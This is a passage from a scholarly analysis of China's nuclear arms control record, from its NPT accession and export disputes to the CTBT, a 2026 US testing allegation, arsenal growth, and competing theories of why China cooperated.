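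After publicity about the reactor the previous year, Algeria agreed in February 1992 to let IAEA inspectors into it, slightly before China joined the NPT. Algeria joined the treaty in 1995.

The first serious dispute over China's conduct as a party to the treaty concerned Pakistan. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani laboratory that was enriching uranium for weapons and did not admit inspectors. The magnets support the rotors in enrichment centrifuges. The order was worth only about $70,000, and China's leaders may not have known about it.

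Under the NPT's definition, Pakistan was a state without nuclear weapons, so the magnet sale arguably broke China's promises not to help such states make nuclear weapons and not to sell them nuclear equipment without safeguards. But because the treaty does not list the goods it covers, China could maintain that the magnets were ordinary industrial parts.

After the Clinton administration threatened sanctions, China pledged in May 1996 not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities in any country, and the administration later said that China had kept its word, according to Gill and Medeiros. The pledge was clearer than the NPT's rule because it covered assistance in general, which left less room to argue about particular parts.

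### The 1997 bargain over Iran

Washington found it harder to object to China's nuclear sales to Iran, since the NPT allowed them under safeguards. IAEA inspectors had visited several undeclared Iranian sites in 1992 and 1993 and found nothing improper. The Americans argued that almost any nuclear assistance would still help a secret weapons programme.

China gave up its Iranian projects one at a time. In October 1992 it cancelled a 20-megawatt research reactor for "technical reasons", though some observers thought it was protecting its tariff status in the United States. In September 1995 Qian Qichen told the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, that China had cancelled the sale of two 300-megawatt power reactors. Chinese and Iranian officials blamed technical and financial disagreements, and some analysts believed them. But an American official who took part in the talks told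 Gill and Medeiros that the United States and China had discussed how China could back out without losing face.

On the day President Jiang Zemin met President Clinton in Washington in October 1997, China gave the Americans a confidential written assurance that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It would finish two projects that did not worry the United States, but would not supply the power reactors or a plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In return, Clinton put into effect the nuclear cooperation agreement that China and the United States had signed in 1985.

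China had wanted that agreement badly in the early 1980s, but by 1997 its nuclear industry could buy technology from France, Russia and Canada and was not pressing for the agreement. Several Chinese officials said their leaders had dropped the Iranian deals mainly to improve relations with the United States. A promise made for that reason was likely to weaken if relations soured. Later in 1997, a foreign ministry official implied that China had kept the option of resuming nuclear exports to Iran, and China officially described the reactor sale as "suspended", but it has not revived the sale. Iran built a conversion plant itself, reportedly from Chinese drawings.

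American pressure worked less well on missiles. In 1988 China privately promised to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, but it kept helping Iran make its own version. In the early 1990s it agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries, if the United States lifted sanctions. Chinese companies then reportedly sold Iran machine tools and guidance equipment, which China's narrow reading of its promise allowed. China has kept its nuclear promises better, probably in part because reactors are few, large and hard to hide.

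### Export laws and the suppliers' groups

China published its first regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997 and added rules for dual-use goods in June 1998. The United States had urged both. A reorganisation in 1998 also separated the officials who reviewed nuclear exports from the company that profited from them, ending a conflict of interest that had existed since the 1980s. But Gill and Medeiros warned that, with so many agencies changing at once, some illicit exports might slip through.

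On 16 October 1997, less than two weeks before Jiang's summit with Clinton, China joined the Zangger Committee. Its members are NPT parties that keep a common list of equipment they will export only under safeguards. The committee requires safeguards on the exported item, but not on the buyer's other nuclear facilities.

Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had applied a stricter rule, requiring buyers other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, which Pakistan would not do. China joined the group only in 2004 and then continued to supply Pakistan with power reactors. It argued that an earlier agreement covered them, but other members disputed this. The reactors are under IAEA inspection, however, and the NPT permits them. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the same rule, which made it harder to object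 to China's sales.

Nearly all the changes in China's export policy between 1992 and 1998 followed an American threat or offer. The NPT still helped the United States press China. When Chinese magnets turned up in Pakistan, American officials could accuse China of breaking its own commitments, whereas they had to offer something in return for concessions on Iran. China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 fits the pattern of threats and offers less well, because China already had its cooperation agreement with the United States.

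### Why China has not ratified the test ban

The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for it and 51 against, short of the two-thirds it needed. China's government had sent the treaty to the National People's Congress by 2000, which has never approved it.

Sha (2014), in *US can untie the nuclear knot*, blamed the United States, recalling that it had pressed other countries to stop testing and then refused to ratify the ban itself. He took this as proof that Washington wanted to keep its nuclear superiority. "Were the US to ratify the treaty, China would definitely follow," he wrote, though he presented this as his personal view.

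Nobody can test Sha's prediction unless the United States ratifies. It is plausible, because China would find it embarrassing to be the only one of the five nuclear powers that had never ratified. But China could have ratified without waiting for the United States, as Britain and France did in 1998, before the Senate vote, and Russia did in 2000, after it. By waiting, China has kept the legal freedom to resume testing if the United States does, while the United States takes most of the blame for the treaty's failure to take effect.

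### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (United States Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He alleged that the Chinese army had used "decoupling", which means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

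The United States has published little evidence. Eleven days after the speech, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. In September, American officials put the yield at 10 tons of TNT, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

At that time, the test-ban monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events near the test site, twelve seconds apart, according to the organisation that runs it (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield at Hiroshima. These events were far smaller, and the organisation said it could not determine their cause with confidence from its data alone.

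NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal from the region. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which can be a sign of an explosion. But a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a cavity in rock, could in principle hide a test of the size DiNanno described. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that this might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The testers could not be sure in advance how well decoupling would work, and the study called it a difficult technical challenge. Small tests would have some military value. Explosions below 100 tons can help with safety and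 simple low-yield weapons, and somewhat larger ones can help with improved designs.

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the allegation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated this in Geneva on 23 February, according to the Minneapolis Star Tribune. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making his accusation.

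The timing gave the Americans another possible motive. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired the day before the speech, and Washington wanted China in whatever replaced it. Batool argues in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the accusation could put pressure on China to negotiate and also make American testing easier to justify. Neither motive would make the accusation false. By mid-February no other government had confirmed it, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a paper from the Polish research institute PISM.

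Satellite photographs show new buildings, drilling and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur. This work suggests that China wants to be able to test again, but not that it has done so. Inspectors cannot visit the site to check, because the CTBT is not yet in force.

The two governments discussed the matter quietly during 2026, alongside meetings of the five nuclear powers. In October CNN reported that they were considering visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) repeats CNN's claim that China had raised the idea first, but senior Chinese officials denied this to Arms Control Today on 9 October. On 8 October, Yeaw had repeated the accusation at an American event at the United Nations. The American mission had called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" when it announced the event, and several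 diplomatic observers called Yeaw's presentation confrontational.

### The growth of China's arsenal

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. Their *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* gives about 600 for March 2025, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *China* gives 500 for the start of 2024. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate, in the low 200s, was probably too low.

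These numbers are uncertain because China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues can account for more than 600 warheads only by assuming that China has made up to 160 for its new missile silos. China has built 320 of these silos in three desert fields since 2020, and the Pentagon believes that more than 100 contain missiles. China apparently stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles.

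The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it also reported in 2025 that production had slowed, and it no longer repeats an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. To build many more than that, it would have to produce more of these materials. It is building two reactors that could produce plutonium, which it says are for civilian use. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA since 2017.

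China's build-up may be defensive. Silos and early-warning satellites would help it strike back after an attack, and Chinese strategists have worried since at least the 1990s that American missile defences could stop a small force. The United States and Russia already have similar silos and warning systems. But a larger force would also give China's leaders more options in a war over Taiwan, whatever their reasons for building it.

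China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces, so it has not broken one. It says that it keeps them at "the minimum level required for national security", but it has never explained how many weapons that means. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control, which DiNanno called "insufficient", reaffirmed its established nuclear policy. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has abandoned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, although the Pentagon thinks it might break the promise if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule.

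### China's refusal to accept three-way limits

Trump wants China to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms control talks. China has replied that this would be "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" at this stage because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It says the countries with the largest arsenals must first make deep cuts. The Chinese news site Guancha summarised this position in October 2026.

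China has a reasonable case. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, roughly six times as many as China, and Russia has more. A freeze would preserve this gap, and China made a similar complaint about the test ban in 1963. Equal ceilings near American levels would let China keep building for years.

But the United States and Russia have each cut their stockpiles by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, far more than the half that China first asked for. China still has not said publicly what number would be enough. Its smaller arsenal also does not explain why it avoids more modest talks. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

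China's diplomats repeated the refusal at the NPT review conference in New York, which opened on 27 April 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China had "no interest" in the multilateral talks Washington proposed and called them an attempt to shift American responsibilities onto others. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that China and Russia instead urged the United States to consider a Russian offer to observe New START's limits, which covered only American and Russian forces, for another year.

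The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Meanwhile, the five nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), later versions no longer criticized countries expanding their arsenals, which could have embarrassed China. They also omitted the language on no first use, a policy China had been promoting since 1964.

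On the last day, the United States tried to save the part of the draft about improving future reviews. The full draft would have let other countries question the nuclear powers in person about their national reports. China opposed adopting one part alone, calling this "selective", and Russia also objected. China's representative nevertheless described the NPT, which his government had once called a fraud, as the "cornerstone" of non-proliferation and disarmament.

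### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the presidents of China, Russia and the United States had met as a group. They issued a declaration of four short points. The first three concerned reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined oil products, and limits on the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

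They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limiting their arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The declaration also left out nuclear testing and no first use, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient" and points out that in January 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held their own nuclear dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no arms control agreement.

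In his own remarks, Xi said nuclear weapons "should be completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The wording is close to what China proposed in 1963. But Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he did not repeat China's condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will join arms control with them.

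Xi may simply have wanted to avoid an argument with his guests. Trump had told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese answered by asking whether he would reduce his own by 2,000, more than half of the American stockpile. If Trump's account is accurate, China was still asking for deep American cuts but had given him a specific number.

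## Which explanation fits: security, status, low cost or learning?

China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never agreed to limit how many nuclear weapons it has. Any explanation of its change of course has to account for such refusals as well as the agreements it signed. Scholars have offered four main explanations, and each is useful only if China could have acted in a way that would disprove it.

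According to the security explanation, China accepted arms control limits once it could retaliate against a nuclear attack and had less reason to fear one. The explanation would be wrong if China had accepted a serious limit while it was weak or threatened, or refused a harmless one while it was strong and safe.

One version of the status explanation is that China joined treaties once other governments treated it as a great power. Another is that it joined when its reputation needed repair. These versions need separate tests because the first applies when a country's standing is high and the second when it is low, so anyone free to choose between them afterwards could explain almost any decision.

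The low-cost explanation is that China signed only agreements that did not constrain it. If China signed even one that did, the explanation would be wrong. Refusing an agreement that would not have constrained it would also count against the explanation, though less decisively.

Learning can mean that contact with arms control bodies changed what Chinese officials believed about nuclear weapons. It can also mean that their beliefs stayed the same but they began to care what the other members thought of China. In both cases, cooperation should begin after contact and increase as contact increases.

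### Seven decisions compared

| Decision | China's capability | Its recognition | Cost of accepting | Who else had joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963: rejects the Partial Test Ban Treaty | No bomb yet | Outside the UN | High: no open-air test of its first bomb | More than 100 states within months, but not France |
| 1968: rejects the NPT | Atomic and hydrogen bombs, few missiles | Outside the UN, but offered nuclear rank by the treaty | Low: no limit on its own weapons | Most states supported the treaty, but not France or India |
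| 1973: signs the Latin American protocol | Small force, unable to reach Latin America | UN seat; Nixon has visited | Almost none | The United States and Britain, but not the Soviet Union |
| 1984: joins the IAEA, having promised safeguards on exports | First missiles able to reach the United States | UN seat; full relations with Washington | Moderate: some export customers lost | The other four nuclear powers and most other states |
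| 1992: joins the NPT | Established retaliatory force, still testing | Same rank, but reputation damaged by Tiananmen | Low: mainly made earlier promises binding | About 150 states; France had said it would |
| 1996: signs the CTBT | New warhead for mobile missiles probably finished | One of the five nuclear powers in the talks | High for its weapons designers | The other four signed the same day; India refused |
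| Since 1996: refuses limits on its arsenal | Growth to about 620 warheads | Recognised great power | High, unless the ceiling is near American levels | Only the United States and Russia have had such limits |

### Security

Security explains well why China rejected the test ban in 1963, when it was about to test its first bomb above ground, but it is a poor explanation for why China rejected the NPT in 1968. The NPT let China keep its weapons and would have barred West Germany, Japan and India from acquiring their own if they joined. A government thinking only of its safety had good reason to welcome that, even if it preferred not to sign.

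The security explanation also fits the timing of the 1992 accession poorly. By 1985 China had missiles that could reach the United States, and Deng Xiaoping thought a major war unlikely for a long time. Both conditions for restraint had been met, yet China waited another six years to announce that it would join. China signed the test ban in 1996, which was not an especially safe year either. In March, six months before the signing, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area near Taiwan while China was firing missiles into the sea there.

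In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, Lewis (2004) defends a different security explanation, that China's leaders never thought they needed a large nuclear force. The title comes from the memoirs of Nie Rongzhen, a marshal who helped direct the early weapons programme and wanted just enough weapons to hit back. Lewis estimated in 2004 that China had about 80 operational warheads, all for land-based missiles and kept in storage, though it could have afforded many more. He infers that its leaders believed a few warheads would deter an attack however many the enemy had, and that they feared losing control of weapons on alert more than a surprise attack.

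A government with these beliefs would lose little by ending tests. Lewis points to a 1986 report to the party's Central Committee by Yu Min and another leading weapons designer, Deng Jiaxian. They wrote that American and Soviet warheads had nearly reached their theoretical limits, so the two superpowers would support a test ban for political reasons. They recommended testing faster, to finish a warhead for China's first solid-fuelled mobile missiles. In 1994 the US State Department noted evidence that China planned to suspend testing in 1996. On Lewis's account, China stopped testing when it had what it needed. It also stood to gain from a treaty that would make it harder for India to develop a hydrogen bomb.

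The 1986 report is good evidence that China planned for a ban. It is weaker evidence that anyone in the weapons programme wanted one, since they could have been hurrying to meet a deadline they disliked. It also undermines any account in which foreign criticism surprised China into stopping.

Security explains China's recent refusals better than its decision to join the treaty in 1992. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, and American missile defences could reduce the number that reach their targets. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) describes a Chinese tradition of arms control shaped by being the weaker side. China has tried to protect its military modernisation, given building up its forces priority over reassuring others, and kept much secret. The test ban is the obvious exception, because it slowed that modernisation.

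If the security explanation is right and China accepts restraint once it can retaliate, it should have become more willing to accept it as its force grew. So far it has not. A defender of the explanation can answer that American defences keep raising the number of missiles China needs. That may be true, but unless somebody can say in advance how many would be enough, the explanation fits any refusal.

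### Status and recognition

The record does not fit well with the version of the status explanation in which China cooperated once it was treated as a great power. China rejected the status of nuclear-weapon state that the NPT offered it in 1968, and it did not join until two decades after it got its UN seat and thirteen years after it established full relations with Washington.

Mukherjee (2022), in *Ascending Order*, offers a more careful theory of how rising powers respond to international rules. He argues that they cooperate when the club of great powers is open to them and the procedures for making rules are fair. In his account, India feared China's bomb but supported non-proliferation as long as it could hope to join the nuclear powers as an equal. The NPT ended that hope, and Mukherjee thinks this is why India rejected the treaty and went on to test a bomb.

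The NPT recognized China, but not India, as a nuclear-weapon state, and both refused to join. Recognition was therefore not enough for China. Unfair procedure may explain its refusal, because the United States and the Soviet Union had written the treaty without consulting Beijing. It would also help explain why China signed the 1996 test ban, which it had helped negotiate. But China joined the NPT in 1992 even though the text had not changed since 1968. It still had no part in writing the treaty, though it could hope for a say in its extension.

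A review of *Ascending Order* also objects that the theory treats each state as a single rational actor and leaves out disagreements among its leaders. Those disagreements mattered a good deal in China's case. China was a recognised great power, but its weapons laboratories and foreign ministry wanted different things from the test ban.

The version about repairing China's reputation fits the early 1990s much better. Larson and Shevchenko argue that the Tiananmen killings badly damaged China's standing as a great power, and that much of its foreign policy since the Cold War has aimed to restore it. China decided to join the NPT two years after the killings, during a diplomatic campaign to end its isolation. Zhan, by contrast, writes of China's rising status in the same period. Since both accounts explain the same decision, an argument from status can easily fit the facts whether China's status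 was rising or falling.

Larson and Shevchenko draw on social identity theory, a psychological theory that groups want to be both well regarded and distinctive. A lower-ranked group can imitate those above it, compete with them, or claim to excel at something else. This makes good sense of China's habit of joining on its own terms. China ended atmospheric tests by its own announcement, promised no first use while the other nuclear powers did not, and attached a list of demands to its NPT accession. The theory is less useful for predicting what China will do, because a government can seek status either by denouncing a treaty or by joining it.

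A concern for reputation could have contributed both to China's rejection of the NPT in 1968 and to its decision to join in 1991. China was badly isolated in 1968, but made no attempt to repair its reputation with the governments that supported the treaty. Its leaders wanted the approval of revolutionaries and of poor countries that resented the superpowers. By 1991 they needed the goodwill of foreign investors, the Japanese government and the US Congress, and most poor countries had joined the treaty. If reputation did matter both times, the important change was in whose approval the leaders wanted, which resulted largely from Deng's decision to open the economy.

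China's reputation improved less than its leaders might have hoped. According to The National Interest, China made substantial progress on non-proliferation in the 1990s but was still known as a country "willing to sell almost anything to anybody". Its leaders could still have been seeking a better reputation and overestimated how much a treaty would help.

### Low cost

American officials often favour the simplest explanation, that China supports arms control when it limits other countries. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes several of them. Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under President Obama, said that China did not appear "the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its own weapons.

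Much of the record supports him. Gill and Medeiros point out that none of the nuclear agreements China joined before 1996 limited, in practice, its arsenal or where it put its weapons. China promised to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the ocean floor, where it had none. The NPT did not limit its arsenal either.

But the NPT required just as little of China in 1968, when China refused to join. By 1992 joining had become easier in one respect, because Pakistan no longer needed as much of the help that the treaty forbids. This does not explain the refusal in 1968, when China had little nuclear help to give anyone. Light obligations may have been necessary for China to join, but they were not sufficient.

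The test ban is a more serious problem, because it hampered China's weapons development. Lewis cites American intelligence assessments that China would need more tests to develop a lighter warhead comparable to the American W-88. John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded in 2001 that the ban would make it harder for China to put several warheads on one mobile missile. Such missiles would be useful against American defences.

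China announced a moratorium on nuclear tests without waiting for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to take effect and, as far as anyone has established, has kept it. Its scientists have had to manage without full-scale tests for thirty years. If the American allegation about 2020 is correct, they were prepared to cheat on a small scale, which would suggest that the restriction hindered them. China never ratified the treaty, which may never take effect because India will not sign, and China helped to write the clause that allows India to block it. But a government that wanted India bound presumably wanted the treaty in force, at least if India could be brought in.

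### Johnston's argument about social influence

In *Social States* (Johnston 2007), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examines China's part in security institutions between 1980 and 2000. He chose China's signature of the test ban as a hard case for a theory about how states learn to cooperate. He asks why a rising power would restrict itself without gaining a military advantage, and looks for the answer in how years of dealing with one another affect diplomats.

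Johnston distinguishes three processes. In mimicking, newcomers who do not yet know the rules copy what others do. In persuasion, they change their minds about how the world works. In social influence, they keep their old beliefs but conform because they want praise and fear shame.

Mimicking describes how China's behavior could change in its first years at the Geneva disarmament conference without anyone in Beijing changing their views on nuclear weapons. Ambrosetti (2010), in a French review of the book, considers the account of this period one of its best parts. China's diplomats needed experts and working papers because other delegations had them. They gradually stopped making speeches for show and began to argue about technical points. The experts they recruited then had a professional interest in staying involved, and gained influence at home as the negotiations became more complicated.

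Johnston uses the test ban to illustrate social influence. In a summary published by the United States Institute of Peace, he argues that a government feels this pressure only if it already identifies to some extent with the group judging it. It may want to resemble countries it likes, gain prestige for its own sake, or avoid appearing inconsistent. The last motive fits China particularly well, because it had called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons since 1963 and would have looked foolish opposing a ban on testing them.

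Johnston expects the pressure to be strongest when the group is large, votes by majority, negotiates over who gives up what, and gives its members' diplomats little freedom to act on their own. Economists and political scientists generally expect large groups to find cooperation harder, but Johnston thinks a larger group has more people to praise or shame a government. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so it did not meet all his conditions, although a consensus rule also makes a lone objector very conspicuous.

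Johnston argues largely by ruling out material reasons for signing. China did not want the treaty at first, and its early positions seemed meant to buy time for testing. By the end of 1995 its leaders had apparently decided that the treaty would probably be finished and they would have to sign. They still had two tests to go, so they could not be confident that their new warheads worked. They also could not count on India to keep the treaty from taking effect, because India had not yet made clear that it would stay out. Johnston adds that nobody offered China a substantial reward for signing or threatened it with substantial punishment. The US Congress was itself hostile to the treaty.

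The remaining explanation is China's concern for its image. According to Ambrosetti, Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese participants and practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore. His Chinese sources spoke of a "great international trend" and of "psychological pressure" to join once the other four nuclear powers had committed themselves. They said China was a responsible power and would have been isolated if it had refused. Zou Yunhua, the army officer on the Chinese delegation, wrote openly that China had to protect its image among developing countries. Johnston considered this an unusually frank admission from a government that normally denies giving in to pressure.

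Johnston also looked at cases where pressure failed. China refused to sign the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, and it resisted criticism of its human rights record. Yet in 1996 it had accepted stricter rules on how such mines are made, which cost its army money. Johnston's explanation of the difference, which Ambrosetti finds illuminating, is that the criticism over human rights was weaker than it seemed and that campaigning organisations had pushed the Ottawa ban outside the usual negotiations between governments. The United States and Russia did not sign it either, so refusing did not isolate China.

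### The critics

Ambrosetti objects to Johnston's sharp distinction between material power and reputation. A good reputation can bring a government investment, allies and influence at home, and powerful states strongly influence who gets condemned. Johnston's claim that China faced no material pressure is also a little too strong. Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995 over the tests and might have gone further. The sum was small, but the freeze shows that disapproval was already costing China money.

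Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that Johnston conducted the interviews between 1996 and 2001 and that all were anonymous. Other scholars therefore cannot easily check them. The people he could reach were also likely to be diplomats and arms control specialists, who had spent the most time with foreigners. They may have sincerely believed that image was decisive without knowing what persuaded the party's top leaders.

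Lewis makes the fullest criticism of Johnston's account of the test ban. His interviewees also talked about China's image, but when he asked them directly about foreign pressure, they denied that it had mattered much. Johnston's interviewees said the same, and he concluded that they were reluctant to admit that pressure could move China. Lewis thinks it is simpler and less patronising to believe them. He also points out that Zou gave six reasons for signing, only one of which was image. The others included China's limited need for tests and the treaty's value in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. More interviews would not settle this disagreement, because Lewis and Johnston draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.

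China's behaviour in the negotiations offers firmer evidence. Lewis asks why China did not stop testing and refuse to sign. Most of the criticism concerned its tests, and a moratorium would have ended them without admitting foreign inspectors. He concludes that China must have wanted something from the treaty itself, such as a restraint on India or some reassurance about American intentions. The question is a good one, but Lewis underestimates how awkward a refusal would have been. Once the other four nuclear powers had signed, China would have been the only one of the five outside the treaty, as it risked being with the NPT in 1991.

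Lewis also thinks that a government desperate for approval would not have risked the whole treaty over the voting requirement for approving an inspection. Johnston had already answered this point, writing that China bargained over the details because it had accepted the main terms. Both could be right if the leadership wanted to sign, but only on acceptable terms. Washington compromised before anyone could find out whether China would really have rejected the treaty.

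Lewis is less convincing when he denies that China slowed the talks. Observers in Geneva reported that China had helped to prevent the treaty from being finished before the NPT conference of April 1995. China's long defence of peaceful nuclear explosions also looks like delay, or at least a way to keep delay possible. However, the United States did not accept a complete ban until August 1995, so the treaty could hardly have been finished much earlier than it was.

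### A second treaty in the same room

Johnston's theory can be tested on the next treaty on the agenda in Geneva, which would have banned the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Johnston had expected China to take part because, as in the test-ban talks, backing out would hurt its image with the same audience. Instead, China blocked the conference's programme of work from 1999 to 2003. It would not let talks begin unless the conference also negotiated on weapons in outer space, which the United States refused to do.

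Lewis attributes this to security. Early in 1999 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, announced more money for national missile defence. China then linked the two subjects, and in March President Jiang Zemin went to Geneva to condemn the American plans. China relaxed its demand in June 2002, just after the United States and Russia signed a treaty reducing their deployed warheads.

The case also counts against the low-cost explanation. China was no longer believed to be producing material for weapons, and had enough for the modernisation that American intelligence expected, so it would have given up rather little by accepting a ban on future production. Yet it refused even to start negotiating, apparently because it wanted to keep the option of building a much larger arsenal if American defences improved.

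Lewis does not think this disproves Johnston's theory. The United States was also refusing to compromise, so China could share the blame, and China protected itself further by publishing proposals jointly with Russia and others. Beijing also had new reasons to feel both less safe and less respected. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia without the Security Council's approval when Jiang spoke, and in May 1999 American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

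Neither Johnston's nor Lewis's account of the Chinese arsenal has held up entirely. In the 1990s Johnston had suggested that, unless arms control restrained it, China might build a larger and more flexible force with early-warning satellites. In 2004 Lewis could fairly object that this was not happening. China has since built hundreds of missile silos and is deploying early-warning satellites. Lewis had warned that American plans would make it harder for China to stay restrained, but he expected China to respond by threatening American command and intelligence systems before it copied American forces. Perhaps China's leaders were never as convinced as he thought that a few warheads were enough, or perhaps they were and later changed their minds.

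### American pressure and Chinese bureaucracies

The four explanations largely leave out bargaining, in which one government uses rewards or threats to change another's policy. In the research that led to his book *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros argues that American policy was the main cause of the changes in China's nuclear and missile exports after 1980. He thinks that in some cases China would probably not have changed without it, and that in others it hastened a change already under way. The United States offered trade and technology, and it imposed sanctions on China six times in about two decades over exports related to weapons of mass destruction.

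According to Medeiros, how well American pressure worked depended on whether Chinese officials accepted the rule in question, whether the government could enforce it, and what else China wanted from its foreign policy at the time. The pressure achieved much more on nuclear exports than on missiles. It also led Chinese officials to regard some of their promises as part of the relationship with Washington, to be kept while that relationship was good.

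Bargaining explains the safeguards China promised in the 1980s better than learning does, since the foreign ministry's disarmament specialists took no part in those negotiations. It cannot explain the Latin American protocol of 1973, for which China received nothing in return. Medeiros does not use bargaining to explain the test ban, since his cases concern exports and missile defence.

Gill and Medeiros explain China's policy through both foreign pressure and politics inside the Chinese government. Pressure had more effect when some part of that government could use it in an internal argument. The foreign ministry set up a department of arms control in 1997 and then expanded it while the rest of the bureaucracy was shrinking. The department's officials had to answer foreign complaints, so they had good reason to take them seriously. This explains how criticism abroad reached the leadership,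 but not why the leaders sided with the diplomats over the armed forces, whose support they also needed.

Gill and Medeiros also describe a smaller case of social influence. In August 1995 the members of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a group that discusses Asian security, encouraged one another to publish statements of their defence policies. China issued its first white paper on arms control three months later. Foreign governments reacted more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and diplomats asked for a fuller paper. Army officers led the drafting of that one, which came out in 1998. The papers contained little that was not already public, so China gave up almost nothing to earn the praise.

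Praise mattered less when it conflicted with Beijing's claim to Taiwan. China reported its arms trade to a UN register every year, but stopped in the late 1990s because the United States listed its exports to Taiwan there. Gill and Medeiros find no sign that the leaders who signed the test ban had come to believe in cooperative security. As far as the public record shows, those leaders justified signing by China's national interests.

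This counts against the stronger form of learning, in which officials change their minds. The years since 1996 are a problem for the weaker form too. China now has many more arms control specialists and has spent 46 years in the Geneva conference, but it has joined no major nuclear treaty in the last thirty years. Johnston could reply that China has faced little pressure to accept limits on its warheads, because only two countries have ever had such limits. Britain and France have no treaty limits on their arsenals, and few governments shame them for it.

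### What cannot be separated, and what would help

Most of the possible causes changed over the same period, between 1978 and 1988. China's relations with Washington improved, its forces became harder to destroy, its economy opened, and it began to train arms control specialists. Any of these could have made it more willing to accept rules. Statistics can't separate their effects using only seven decisions by one government, particularly when each decision influenced the next.

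The years from 1989 to 1991 offer a slightly clearer comparison. China's nuclear forces changed little, and the danger of a Soviet attack continued to fall. But its reputation suddenly worsened, first because of Tiananmen and then because of the Algerian reactor, and it decided to join the NPT soon afterwards. This is the best evidence that repairing its image mattered. However, France announced its own accession in the same period, and the end of the Cold War weakened China's position in Washington. Fear of standing alone, fear of American trade penalties and a wish to be respected would all have been reasons to join.

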